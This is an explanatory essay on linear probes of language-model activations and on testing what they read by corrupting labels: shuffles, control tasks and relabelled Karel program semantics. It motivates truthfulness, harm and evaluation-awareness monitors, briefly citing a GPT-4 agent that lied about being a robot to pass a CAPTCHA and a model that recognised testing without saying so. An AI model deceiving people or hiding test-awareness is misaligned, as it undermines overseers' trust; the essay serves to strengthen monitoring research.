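# Targeted label corruption as a test of what truthfulness, harmfulness and evaluation-awareness probes read

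## What a probe measures and what it means to corrupt one concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. Later layers use this vector, but a person can't tell what the numbers represent just by looking at them.

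A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a concept, such as whether a statement is true. The property it should read is its target concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the usual procedure. They start from texts with a label of 1 or 0, run each text through the language model, save the activations from one layer near the middle, and fit the probe to the labels. For a linear probe the fit produces a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *x*, and a constant *b*. The probe's score is then

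*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*.

Kramár and colleagues average this score over all the tokens of a text. Others score a single token, often the full stop at the end of a sentence. There are two common ways to find *w*. Logistic regression adjusts *w* until the scores give the right labels a high probability. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation of the 0 examples from the average activation of the 1 examples. Both methods produce a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

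Researchers test the probe on labelled texts held out from training. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A value of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups completely but ranks them in reverse, often because it reads another property that runs opposite to the target concept in that test.

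### What people want probes for

One use of probes is lie detection. A model's output alone cannot show whether it is honest, so researchers look for other evidence, sometimes in the model's written reasoning. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recall a GPT-4 agent that wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told a person it had impaired vision to get help with a CAPTCHA. Such notes may become less informative as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites the improvement as a reason to inspect activations directly.

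There is also some reason to expect language models to represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false statements beside other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, because this helped it predict the text that followed.

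Google already uses probes for harmful content in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds only its own running cost, because the language model computes the activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the bill. A probe can also score each token while the model is still writing, so a system can interrupt a harmful answer midway, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) proposes. Google's work and this paper both stress that requests for attack and requests for defence look very much alike. A probe that learned to respond to the vocabulary of hacking would flag many attackers, but also many people who are securing their own systems.

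Researchers also want to know when a model registers that it is being tested, since good behaviour in a test means less if the model can tell the test from real use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that, during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model was aware of being tested but never said so. Their tool translates activations into sentences and is not a probe, but such cases are why researchers want probes that could detect this unstated awareness with little compute.

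### How an accurate probe can read the wrong thing

True statements of the form "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" are usually more likely sentences than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement, at 0.85 for sentences about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. A probe that read only likelihood would do well on both sets.

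Negation separates truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. On the negated versions of the two datasets, the correlations between truth and likelihood were −0.63 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also built probes that could only have learned likelihood, by training them on non-factual text that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes classified the plain Spanish translations accurately, but they did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true sentences tend to be improbable. Someone who had tested them only on the Spanish translations would have mistaken them for truth probes.

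In Marks and Tegmark's comparison, the probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, which suggests to them that the model represents something about truth beyond plausibility. They concede that their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so the data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Likelihood, prompt format and compliance with instructions are nuisances here, meaning properties distinct from the target concept that may vary with it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) adds writing style to the properties that a probe may capture when they correlate with its training labels.

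A little arithmetic shows how a nuisance gets into a probe. Let *T* be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let *N* be 1 for a likely sentence and 0 for an unlikely one. Suppose that an activation is *T* times a truth direction plus *N* times a likelihood direction, with some noise, and that the two directions are perpendicular and of length one. Now let 90% of the true statements in the training data be likely and 90% of the false ones unlikely. The average true activation then contains 0.9 of the likelihood direction and the average false activation contains 0.1 of it. Subtract one from the other and the probe's direction comes out as the truth direction plus 0.8 of the likelihood direction. Up to a constant, its score is

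*s* = *T* + 0.8*N*.

Without noise, true statements score 1 or 1.8 and false ones score 0 or 0.8, so every true statement outranks every false one and the AUROC is 1, as it would be for a probe that read truth alone. Klein (2026) states the general case in *Decodability Is Not Validity*: for any α between 0 and 1, the scores *T* and *T* + α*N* both have an AUROC of 1, but only *T* + α*N* changes when the nuisance changes and the target does not. In this toy setting, the extra 0.8 disappears if likely sentences are equally common among true and false statements, which is the idea behind decorrelated training.

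Comparing a probe with simple baselines only partly guards against spurious correlations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for a test-awareness probe, compared with 0.517 for a random control probe, 0.584 for a classifier using only prompt length, and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The comparison shows that neither length nor special characters alone can account for the result. The paper also takes the gap as proof that the probe learned meaningful features and did not merely exploit spurious correlations, which goes too far because the probe could still be responding to, say, the layout of a multiple-choice question.

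### Three different questions

An AUROC on held-out data answers a question about decodability, meaning how well a probe predicts held-out labels of the concept. This is weaker evidence than it looks, in both directions. Information can be present in an activation in a form that no linear probe recovers, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, so a failed probe does not prove the concept absent. And a successful one may owe its success to its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes the point with a camera: nobody thinks a camera has learned to classify images just because one can train a classifier on its pictures. (The same piece describes control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can simply memorise.)

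Probe specificity is the degree to which a probe's score follows the target concept rather than a nuisance. It is different from specificity in statistics, which is the true-negative rate. Probe specificity is always relative to a named nuisance. For example, an experiment can show that a truth probe's score doesn't depend on a statement's likelihood without showing whether it depends on a confident tone.

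Whether the model uses what the probe reads is a separate question, and answering it requires altering the activations and observing the output. Klein explicitly distinguishes what a probe reads from what the model uses, and anyone who runs a monitor should too. An operator who needs an alarm for harmful requests can use a probe whose direction plays no part in the model's behaviour, as long as the alarm tracks harm. Targeted label corruption is a way to test specificity.

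### Corrupting one concept and leaving the rest

Strictly, targeted label corruption means changing the target concept's labels while leaving the inputs, the activations and the links between labels and nuisance variables unchanged. More broadly, it means any intervention that changes only the target concept.

"Targeted label corruption" is not an established term, but "label corruption" is. *Curriculum Loss* (2019) defines it as corruption that affects only the labels and leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Machine-learning researchers mostly treat it as a problem that methods should withstand. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) mislabels some of the data used to compute steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and finds that a more robust way of averaging reduces the harm with up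 to 30% of the data corrupted. In a specificity test, the experimenter instead deliberately corrupts the labels for one concept and infers from the probe's response what the probe had been relying on.

There are three places to inflict it.

To corrupt the probe's labels, the experimenter assigns new labels to the same texts and trains a fresh probe on the model's unchanged activations. Only this intervention can meet the strict definition, and not every version of it does. A global shuffle reassigns labels at random across the whole dataset, which destroys the label's link to the nuisance as well as to the concept. A within-group shuffle moves labels only among examples that share a nuisance value, so the nuisance predicts the label as well as before. Coherent relabelling replaces the true labels with another systematic labelling to test whether a probe learns it just as easily. In every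 version, the result describes the dataset and the method of training probes, because the experiment trains a new probe and doesn't test the original.

An experimenter can corrupt a concept by editing the input text while keeping the model and the trained probe fixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of edit, though to build a probe rather than to test one. It has 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request for help, and the other presents it as part of a benchmark or test. Another design varies the concept and a nuisance feature independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) sorts prompts by purpose (test or real use) and separately by format (rigid benchmark template or casual message), so its prompts include casual tests and real requests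 in benchmark format. An experimenter can use these two groups to build a reversed test set, in which the format suggests the wrong purpose in every example. Editing is the weak point of this approach, because changing whether a sentence is true usually changes its likelihood too. The experimenter has to check what else each edit changed.

An experimenter can corrupt a concept by training the model further on material that asserts something false, while keeping the test sentences unchanged. The same sentences then yield different activations, but any nuisance that lies purely in the wording stays the same. The experimenter must decide beforehand whether the target concept is truth in the world or what the model treats as true, because after the training a probe for the former should give the same answers as before and a probe for the latter should reverse them. A model that has learned a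 falsehood will probably also assign higher probability to sentences that state it, so this intervention is poorly suited to telling truth from likelihood.

The predictions for the two pure cases are as follows.

| Where the concept changes | What stays fixed | Probe that reads the concept | Probe that reads a nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (within-group shuffle, new probe) | Texts, activations, the nuisance's link to the label | Accuracy falls to the level that the nuisance alone supports | Accuracy stays where it was |
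| Text (edit to the concept alone) | Model, probe, nuisance | Score moves | Score stays put |
| Text (reversed test set) | Model, probe | AUROC near 1 | AUROC near 0 |
| Model's training (a falsehood taught) | Test texts and their wording | Score reverses on the taught falsehood, if the target is what the model treats as true | Score stays put, if the nuisance lies in the wording |

Real probes often mix the concept with a nuisance, and a reversed test set, where every true statement is unlikely and every false one likely, can fail to reveal this. On such a set, a probe with the score *T* + 0.8*N* gives true statements 1 and false ones 0.8. Without noise the AUROC is still 1, although the gap is so small that a modest amount of noise would lower it. An edit that makes a sentence likelier without changing its truth exposes the mixture, because the score rises by 0.8. A bad probe can also do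 well on the reversed set. Klein notes that a score of −*N*, which depends only on the nuisance, ranks a reversed test set perfectly. On the example's ordinary data, where likelihood and truth agree nine times in ten, that score has an AUROC of 0.1. A high AUROC on the reversed set therefore counts in a probe's favor only if the probe also does well on the ordinary data.

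## Shuffled labels, across the whole dataset and within groups

The simplest way to corrupt a probe's labels is to make them random. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to find out how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. Researchers still cite them when they train probes on random labels, sometimes to justify conclusions about specificity that random labels can't support.

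Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. The probe takes the activation for one word and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" got the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so the overall mix of tags stayed about the same. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorize that word's tag. It can do no better than guessing on words that weren't in the training data.

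Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang got these results (accuracies in percent):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

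The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 point on the real tags and also learns nearly all the random ones, so its advantage is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar in a form that a linear probe misses. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain one, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large network did slightly better with random attachments than with real ones (93.0% against 92.3%), a selectivity of −0.7.

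The method also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe on the first layer is slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. If so, word identity is a confound, and the control task gives an idea of how easily a probe could use it.

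The control accuracy of 71.2% is what the probe achieves when it can only memorise. The probe may be doing something else on the real tags, so memorising doesn't necessarily account for 71.2 of the 97.2 points on the real task.

### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) question why probes should be penalised for memorising, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also find the control task too artificial. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word one fixed tag. The best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for an unknown one. Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at being lookup tables, which isn't obviously what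 researchers want.

Behind this is a disagreement about what probing should measure. Pimentel and colleagues take the goal to be mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the tag:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*),

where *T* is the tag, *R* the activation and H the uncertainty, or entropy. Any probe's performance yields a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe yields a tighter bound. It follows that one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view there is no difference between a probe that has "learned the task" and a representation that encodes it.

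If every sentence gives rise to different activations, those activations together hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. We would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They also accept that researchers may care about how easy the information is to extract, though they call ease hard to define. Selectivity is at least a rough attempt to account for ease of extraction, which I(*T*; *R*) ignores. Someone who wants a linear monitor that takes little compute has good reason to care about it.

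Their replacement for the control task, the control function, is closer to a specificity test. It removes everything from the activation except the nuisance, here the identity of the word. The test then measures how much more the full activation reveals about the tag than the word alone does. With multilingual BERT, another language model, the full activations did better on part-of-speech tagging than fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical dependencies, the gain was positive in every language but never above about 12%. Most of the information that seemed to come from context was available from the words alone.

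Another objection concerns what control accuracy measures. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, since no representation could contain labels drawn at random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this claim on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). They used two ordinary probes and a third method, which places a sequence of vectors before the input and trains them so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They then repeated the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset parameters.

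| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% |
| Network probe | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 35.76% |

Control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe, since even the linear probe loses 13 points between the two columns. The fall for prompting isn't surprising, because its trained vectors act through all of GPT-2 and there is essentially no separate probe. The choice of baseline also changes the ranking of the methods. Selectivity makes prompting look the worst of the three on the trained model, but with the real tags on the reset model, prompting learns by far the least on its own, which is desirable in a probe.

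I think Hewitt and Liang had already relied on this dependence. They ran the same probe on two layers of ELMo and attributed the difference in selectivity to the layers. Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. It can still help someone choose between two probes for the same activations, but it isn't a pure measure of the probe's capacity.

### Why a global shuffle cannot establish specificity

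The most important limit for truth or harmfulness probes, which neither objection addresses, is that high selectivity doesn't show which property a probe reads. It does count against memorising. But a nuisance such as likelihood can also be present in the activations, and a probe that reads it will also do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

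Many studies shuffle the labels across the whole dataset instead of using the word-by-word construction. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect four concepts, including ambition and envy, in short passages. GPT-4o wrote the passages in pairs from a shared sentence template, with the concept present in one and absent in the other. The ambition probe reached 91% accuracy at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. With random training labels, accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer of all seven models they tested. They take this to suggest that the probes depend on a meaningful mapping between activations and labels, rather than a superficial one.

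This doesn't follow, because a probe that read only vocabulary would also have fallen to 50% on random labels. Vocabulary alone separates most of the ambitious passages from the others. When they averaged the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, a probe on the average detected ambition with 87% accuracy. These vectors don't depend on context, so its input was little more than a bag of words. Perhaps the probes at deeper layers read more than that. In longer stories, probes on the latest token followed ambition as it came and went, while probes on a running average did not. The shuffle adds nothing to that evidence. Random-label checks on evaluation-awareness probes have the same weakness.

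The earlier toy example of truth and likelihood makes the problem precise, with the values +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. Let *Y* be the target, truth, and *F* the nuisance, likelihood, and let half of the statements be true and half be likely. Let *r* be the correlation between *Y* and *F*. If the two agree in 80% of the examples, *r* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose that the activation is

*x* = *Y* **a** + *F* **b** + noise,

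where **a** is the truth direction and **b** the likelihood direction, and the noise averages out to zero whatever the values of *Y* and *F*.

Among true statements *F* averages *r*, so the average activation is **a** + *r***b**, and among false statements it is the opposite. As before, a difference-in-means probe picks up some of the nuisance. Up to a constant factor, its direction is

**a** + *r***b**, or **a** + 0.6**b** in the example.

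Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset gives the positive and negative groups the same mix of true and false, likely and unlikely examples. Apart from sampling error, both groups' averages are zero and so is the difference between them, which means the shuffle removes both **a** and **b**.

A probe that reads only *F* agrees with the true labels 80% of the time and with globally shuffled labels 50% of the time. A perfect truth probe's agreement falls from 100% to 50%. Because both probes fall to chance, an observer can't use the fall to tell which one they have.

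### Shuffling within groups

A within-group shuffle permutes labels separately among the likely sentences and among the unlikely ones, which corrupts the labels' link to truth but preserves their link to likelihood. Researchers in medical machine learning worked out this method before it was applied to language-model probes. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) calls it a restricted permutation and applies it to nuisance variables such as a patient's age and gender. With two nuisance variables, one shuffles within each combination, such as young women or older men. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) adds that the nuisance variable keeps its link to the features, because the shuffle moves only labels. The shuffle changes the link between labels and features but preserves the part that runs through the nuisance variable.

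For example, a dataset might contain 500 likely statements, of which 400 are true, and 500 unlikely statements, of which 100 are true. After the within-group shuffle, 400 likely statements and 100 unlikely ones still have positive labels, but they are now chosen at random within each group.

What does the average positive example look like now? Of the 500 positive labels, 400 fall on likely sentences and 100 on unlikely ones, so *F* still averages 0.6. Truth is another matter. The 400 positive examples from the likely group are a random sample of it, so their average *Y* is 0.6. The 100 from the unlikely group have an average *Y* of −0.6. Together that makes (240 − 60)/500 = 0.36, which is *r*². The negative examples mirror this, and the new direction is

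*r*²**a** + *r***b**, or 0.36**a** + 0.6**b**.

The nuisance term is exactly as large as before, while the concept term has shrunk from 1 to 0.36.

*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) explains that the concept survives the within-group shuffle because the shuffle keeps the label proportions in each group, so it tends to give the positive label to examples that really are positive. In the example, the new label matches the old one with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.5 under a global shuffle.

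The direction *r*²**a** + *r***b** equals *r* times (*r***a** + **b**), and training a probe on likelihood gives the direction *r***a** + **b**. So a within-group shuffle in effect trains a likelihood probe on labels that are wrong 20% of the time.

In the following table, **a** and **b** are perpendicular unit vectors, there is no noise, and each probe's test labels are corrupted in the same way as its training labels. The last row, random flips, belongs to the next part of the argument.

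| Labels | Direction | Direction at *r* = 0.6 | Accuracy of the trained probe | Accuracy of a probe that reads only *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | **a** + *r***b** | **a** + 0.6**b** | 100% | 80% |
| Global shuffle | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Within-group shuffle | *r*²**a** + *r***b** | 0.36**a** + 0.6**b** | 80% | 80% |
| Random flips at rate *e* = 0.32 | (1 − 2*e*)(**a** + *r***b**) | 0.36**a** + 0.216**b** | 68% | 61% |

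A probe that reads only the nuisance scores 80% before and after the within-group shuffle, while the probe that found the concept drops from 100% to 80%. This shuffle therefore distinguishes the two probes, and the size of the drop shows how much the activations help predict truth once likelihood is known. Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with a control function measures the same thing in terms of information.

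However, the drop from 100% to 80% shows only that the original probe uses something beyond the nuisance. A probe can do that and still rely heavily on the nuisance. In the example, the original probe reads **a** + 0.6**b**, so it also responds to likelihood, but the drop doesn't show that.

After a within-group shuffle, a probe can score well above chance even when the activations contain no nuisance to read. Suppose they contained truth but no likelihood, so that *x* = *Y***a**. The shuffled labels still match the true ones 68% of the time, so a probe trained on them would score 68%. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) treats the average performance over many such shuffles as a natural measure of how much of the nuisance a classifier has learned. It is therefore worth comparing that average with the accuracy of a classifier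 trained on the nuisance alone. If the nuisance alone gives 80% and the shuffled probe only 68%, the probe hasn't recovered the nuisance.

### Random label noise

Some probes hold up well when a fair share of their training labels are wrong, and one might take this as a sign that they have latched on to the real concept. The same calculation shows otherwise. Flip each label at random with probability *e*, regardless of truth or likelihood. Among the examples now labelled positive, a share 1 − *e* is really positive and a share *e* is really negative. The average activation is

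(1 − *e*)(**a** + *r***b**) − *e*(**a** + *r***b**) = (1 − 2*e*)(**a** + *r***b**).

Flipping a fraction *e* of the labels at random multiplies the length of the probe's direction by 1 − 2*e* but doesn't turn it. With 20% of the labels flipped, the direction is 0.6 times its old length, and with balanced classes the probe still puts every example on the same side of the boundary as before. Given enough training data, its accuracy on clean test labels would be unchanged. The same holds for a probe that reads only likelihood, since the factor applies to both terms. At *e* = 0.5 the direction shrinks to zero, as in a global shuffle, and above that it reverses. In a small dataset the probe will fail at a lower *e*, because sampling error more easily obscures a smaller difference between the two averages.

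Surviving label noise is thus evidence of a strong signal, but that signal may be a nuisance. In the example, the within-group shuffle changes 32% of the labels. Random flips at the same rate also leave the concept term at 0.36, but they cut the nuisance term from 0.6 to 0.216. After the within-group shuffle, likelihood still predicts the labels as well as before, because the shuffle flips 80% of the labels where truth and likelihood disagree and only 20% of those where they agree.

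All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the nuisance, which may not be true of real annotators. If they tend to mark implausible truths as false, their mistakes strengthen the link between label and likelihood and turn the probe towards **b**.

### Within-group shuffles in recent studies

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran both a control task in Hewitt and Liang's style and a within-group shuffle. They let a model reason through a question step by step and saved its activation at every token. They then told the model to answer the same question immediately, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with one of the saved ones. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Over 25 tasks, a linear probe predicted this label from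 the activation with an average AUROC of 0.836 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Position is an obvious confound because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far along the text is. In their "origin control", Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position one random label, shared by all its activations, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random tag. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so every position kept its success rate.

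| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Only the within-position result bears on specificity. A probe that can use only each position's success rate scores barely above chance, so position explains very little of the 0.836. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although one, for a causal judgement task in Qwen, had an AUROC of just 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042. The origin control shows that a probe can tell positions apart to some extent when doing so helps predict the labels.

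Shuffling labels within each position controls only for position. The activations at a given position come from different questions, and the shuffle makes it random which question recovers. A probe that recognised easy questions would therefore also lose its advantage under the shuffle, and would look as selective as one that detected recovery itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas test every probe on questions it has not seen, which stops it from scoring well by memorising particular questions but not by picking up signs that a question is easy.

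*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which again preserves how often each label occurs at each position. The probes track things like the state of nested brackets, and on that task position alone predicts the label 24.23% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 24.15% and 24.32%, while those trained on the real labels scored 100%. This is a very clean result, because the control scored almost exactly what position alone predicts.

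Not every grouped permutation does this job. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, tested whether a model's activations register which question a piece of evidence answers. In one example, letters reminding households to install a smart meter also contain tips for saving electricity, and they cut consumption even in homes that can't install a meter. This challenges the assumption that the letters work only through the meters, but it isn't evidence on whether they also prompt landlords to renovate. Kong and Li built 49 such pairs, repeating the evidence word for word and changing only the question. They trained a linear probe on a separate set of 144 prompts to classify the evidence as favouring the claim, challenging it, leaving it unresolved or having the wrong target. In three models, the probe's balanced accuracy, its average over the three correct answers that occur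 in the pairs, was between 0.654 and 0.659. It got both members right in 18 to 21 pairs.

For the baseline, Kong and Li sorted the training prompts into 18 groups by scenario. Within each group they swapped the names of the four labels at random, so that "favours" might become "wrong target" throughout one scenario and "unresolved" throughout another. They retrained the probe 1,000 times with these shuffled labels, and it never did as well as the original (*p* = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 permutations allow).

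The swaps are a good test for chance, because prompts from one scenario resemble each other and treating them as 144 independent examples would make the result look more certain than it is. But the swaps also break the link between the labels and any nuisance that works the same way across scenarios. If bad-sounding evidence usually means "challenges", a probe can learn that from the real labels but not from the swapped ones. The wording does carry a good deal of information about the labels. A probe given only the evidence scored 0.498 in Qwen2.5, where giving the same answer every time would score 0.333. The pairs rule out wording as the whole explanation. Both prompts in a pair contain the same evidence, so a probe given only the evidence could not get both right, and it got both right in 0 of 49 pairs.

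The choice of groups determines what a shuffle can show. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which studies image-generating models, shuffles labels within levels of a classifier's confidence. Each level has equal numbers of every class, so confidence doesn't predict the label even before the shuffle. In the notation above, *r* is zero, and the within-group shuffle has no link between the nuisance and the label to preserve. The probes fitted the shuffled training labels well but did no better than chance on held-out data. This result is useful for understanding memorisation, but it is little evidence about whether confidence is a confound.

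*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles word categories within bins of tokens matched on frequency, length, vector size, spacing and character type. It also trains a probe on those features alone as the nuisance-only comparison. Matching on this many features guards against more alternative explanations, but it makes the bins small, and shuffling changes nothing in a bin where all examples have the same label. The paper used 20 shuffles for each category, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.048, even for a probe that beats every shuffle.

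### Why some shuffled baselines fall below chance

A probe trained on shuffled labels can score slightly but consistently below chance. For example, in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) shuffled the labels within each participant and retrained their classifiers many times. The shuffled baseline averaged 0.4910 over 40 two-way comparisons when they trained and tested on the same person, and 0.4999 when they tested on a person left out of the training.

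Shuffling keeps the number of positive and negative labels fixed, which can push accuracy on held-out statements below chance. Suppose 100 statements have 50 positive and 50 negative labels, shuffled at random, and one statement with a positive label is held out. The other 99 have 49 positive and 50 negative labels, so a probe that ignores the activations and predicts the more common label will predict negative and be wrong. The reverse happens when the held-out label is negative, so accuracy over all 100 statements is 0%.

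Ordinary splits produce a milder version. Suppose a shuffle within countries leaves ten statements about Peru with five positive and five negative labels, and eight go into training and two into the test. If the training set gets five positives and three negatives, the probe may learn to associate Peru with positive labels, but both test statements are negative. Any imbalance in the training labels is reversed in the test set. A probe that predicted the majority label among the Peru training statements, and guessed when they were tied, would average 28% accuracy on the two held out. In the brain recordings, one participant's labels do not constrain another's in this way, which fits the baseline of almost exactly 0.5 across people.

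Assigning each label by coin toss avoids the problem, because the training labels then carry no information about the test labels. Shuffling labels separately within the training and test sets also avoids it. Mehrafarin and Konstas do this with their five folds, and *From Seeds to Semantics* does it with its splits.

Training on shuffled labels but testing on the true ones has a different effect. The shuffle shrinks the probe's direction almost to nothing, but accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, so the direction's size doesn't matter. In the noiseless example above, the direction left after a global shuffle is a small random mixture of **a** and **b**. Depending on the direction's sign, the probe scores 100% or 0% on the true labels if **a** dominates, and 80% or 20% if **b** does. The average over many shuffles is 50%, but any one of them can be far off.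 Noise in real activations makes this less extreme, but a single shuffled run is still a poor baseline.

A score below chance on shuffled labels thus doesn't show that the probe has learned a nuisance backwards, though on a reversed test set it might. But it does inflate the real probe's selectivity. If the real probe's accuracy is 60% and the baseline is 45%, selectivity is 15 points instead of the 10 it would be against a proper baseline of 50%. Adeika and Osuagwu note that *p*-values from such a baseline are too optimistic. They use other tests to judge whether a decoder beats chance, and use the shuffle only to check that their procedure doesn't produce above-chance accuracy when the labels carry no information.

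## Systematic alternative labels for program meaning and for truth

Random labels give a probe no rule to learn, except for any correlation with a nuisance variable that the shuffle preserves. True labels do follow a rule, so a probe may do better on them simply by learning that rule from the text encoded in the model's activations. Coherent relabelling is a stricter control because the new labels also follow a rule, ideally one that is equally hard to learn. If a probe learns both sets of labels equally well, its success on the true labels is no evidence that the model had already computed the concept.

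### A second meaning for every instruction

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used this method to test whether a language model tracks what a program does or only stores its text. Their programs are written in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, and use five instructions. The instruction "move" takes the robot forward one square unless an obstacle blocks it, "turnLeft" and "turnRight" rotate it by 90 degrees, and "putMarker" and "pickMarker" add and remove a marker. Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditions, so the robot carries out the instructions in order.

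They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs, each six to ten instructions long. In the training text, each program comes after five starting grids and the five grids it turns them into. The text never shows the grid between instructions. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard saved the model's activation, averaged over the layers, as it wrote each instruction. From this activation, the probe predicts the robot's intermediate state after the instruction, namely which way it faces, how far it is from its starting square, and whether it faces an obstacle. Jin and Rinard call the geometric mean of the three accuracies the semantic content. A linear probe reached 63.2% and a network with two hidden layers reached 82.3%.

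Such scores have two possible explanations. The model may represent the robot's state, which the probe reads. Or the activation may contain only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe may have learned from its training labels how to execute them. Jin and Rinard call this second explanation the syntactic record hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang's kind of random labels can't test it, because they would leave no program for the probe to execute.

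Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and changed what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. The "adversarial" version changes all five instructions: move now means turn left, turnRight means move, turnLeft means turn right, pickMarker means turn right and putMarker means turn left. They reran the model's programs from the same starting grids under each new set of meanings, then trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original activations.

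For example, suppose the robot runs the program "move, turnRight, move, putMarker" starting at (0, 0), facing north, with no obstacles nearby. The first coordinate counts squares east and the second counts squares north.

| After the instruction | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| turnRight | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
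| move | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
| putMarker | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), east |

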